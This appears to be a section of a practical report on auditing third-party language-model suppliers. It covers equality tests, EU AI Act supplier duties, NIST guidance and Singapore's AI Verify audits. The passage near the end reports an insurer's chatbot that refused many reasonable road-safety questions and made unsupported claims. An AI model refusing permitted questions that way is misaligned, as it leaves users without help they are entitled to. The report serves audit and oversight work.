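Suppliers don't always announce changes. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for this that needs only a model's answers. It counts two answers to the same prompt as similar if they have the same tokens at the same positions, then calculates

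average similarity within sample 1 + average similarity within sample 2 − 2 × average similarity between the samples

If nothing has changed, the result should be close to zero. In simulations with 20 to 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as compressed weights or a hidden watermark.

The researchers then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 gave answers with a different distribution from that of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A closed model has no published weights to compare with, but the shop can save a sample of its answers and compare later answers with that. The test can also detect side effects of a change made for another purpose. For example, it detected that fine-tuning a model on code had changed the model's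 continuations of Wikipedia text.

A different distribution isn't necessarily worse, so a positive result is a reason to measure errors again. A dishonest supplier might recognise test prompts and send only those to the advertised model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore recommends prompts that look like ordinary traffic.

### What the rules require of suppliers

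Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems and the companies that supply them with models, tools or other components must have a written agreement. It must specify the information, capabilities and technical access the provider needs to meet its own obligations (European Commission, *Article 25*, amended text). However, CERRE, a Brussels think tank, warns in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) that real supply chains are often more complex and changeable than the roles the law defines.

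The EU AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the new deadlines are 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. Providers will also need a plan for monitoring their systems after sale. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for these plans by 2 September 2027, according to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* by the law firm Steptoe.

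The shop's assistant would probably not count as high-risk. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) mentions standalone uses including employment, education and credit assessment, but not customer support. The shop can still ask for similar terms in its contracts. The most useful would be a description of the guard's training data, advance notice of updates, and access to the old reader for long enough to run a swap test.

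In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a voluntary profile for managing the risks of generative AI. One of its twelve risk categories is the integration of third-party components. Two common formats for software inventories, SPDX and CycloneDX, can also record models and datasets. Such an inventory would help the shop notice a version change, but it wouldn't show whether the new reader works with the old guard.

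### What audits have found and what they cost

No published audit appears to follow all five steps, so the evidence comes from work that covers only parts of the procedure. Gao, Liang and Guestrin's test of commercial services is the clearest example of an outside check finding undisclosed differences. The best evidence about complete applications comes from Singapore, where the AI Verify Foundation matched 17 companies with 16 specialist testing firms in 2025. A follow-up programme had supported tests of 30 applications, including customer-support chatbots, by mid-2026, according to the foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026*. Singapore's government announced an accreditation scheme for testers in May 2026.

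The AI Verify Foundation recorded the effort that went into the 2025 tests but did not ask for their results, so nobody can calculate how often the tests found serious faults. Many tests took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, and a few took hundreds of hours. Most used only a few hundred test cases. Testers had difficulty finding or generating suitable test data for 13 of the 17 applications, and for four they lacked detailed records of what happened inside the pipeline.

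Most of the testing firms used a language model to judge at least some answers, and that model may also be mismatched with its inputs. An author from PwC, one of the firms, warns that a judge from the same model family as the application could be biased, although PwC had not observed this in its own tests. If the shop uses a model as a judge, people should check a sample of its verdicts, especially on answers from the new reader.

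AI Verify Foundation's *Verify AI* (2025) describes one of these tests in more detail. Verify AI, a testing firm, examined an insurer's public chatbot, which answers questions about road safety from a document of about 200 pages. The insurer kept the model and its guardrails secret. The firm sent the chatbot about 160,000 queries: 10,000 ordinary ones, 100,000 outside the document's usual scope and 50,000 adversarial ones. The work took about 46 hours, including eight by the insurer's staff, and cost less than £1,000 in fees for commercial language models.

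The chatbot often stated things that its sources did not support, and it refused many reasonable questions about safety. Many of the errors in the accuracy scores were refusals rather than wrong answers. But the testers could see only the final answers, not the passages the chatbot had retrieved, so finding the cause of a failure was slow and uncertain. The clothes shop would have the same difficulty if it recorded only what its customers see. To trace a refusal to the guard, it also needs to log the reader's original answer and the guard's verdict.
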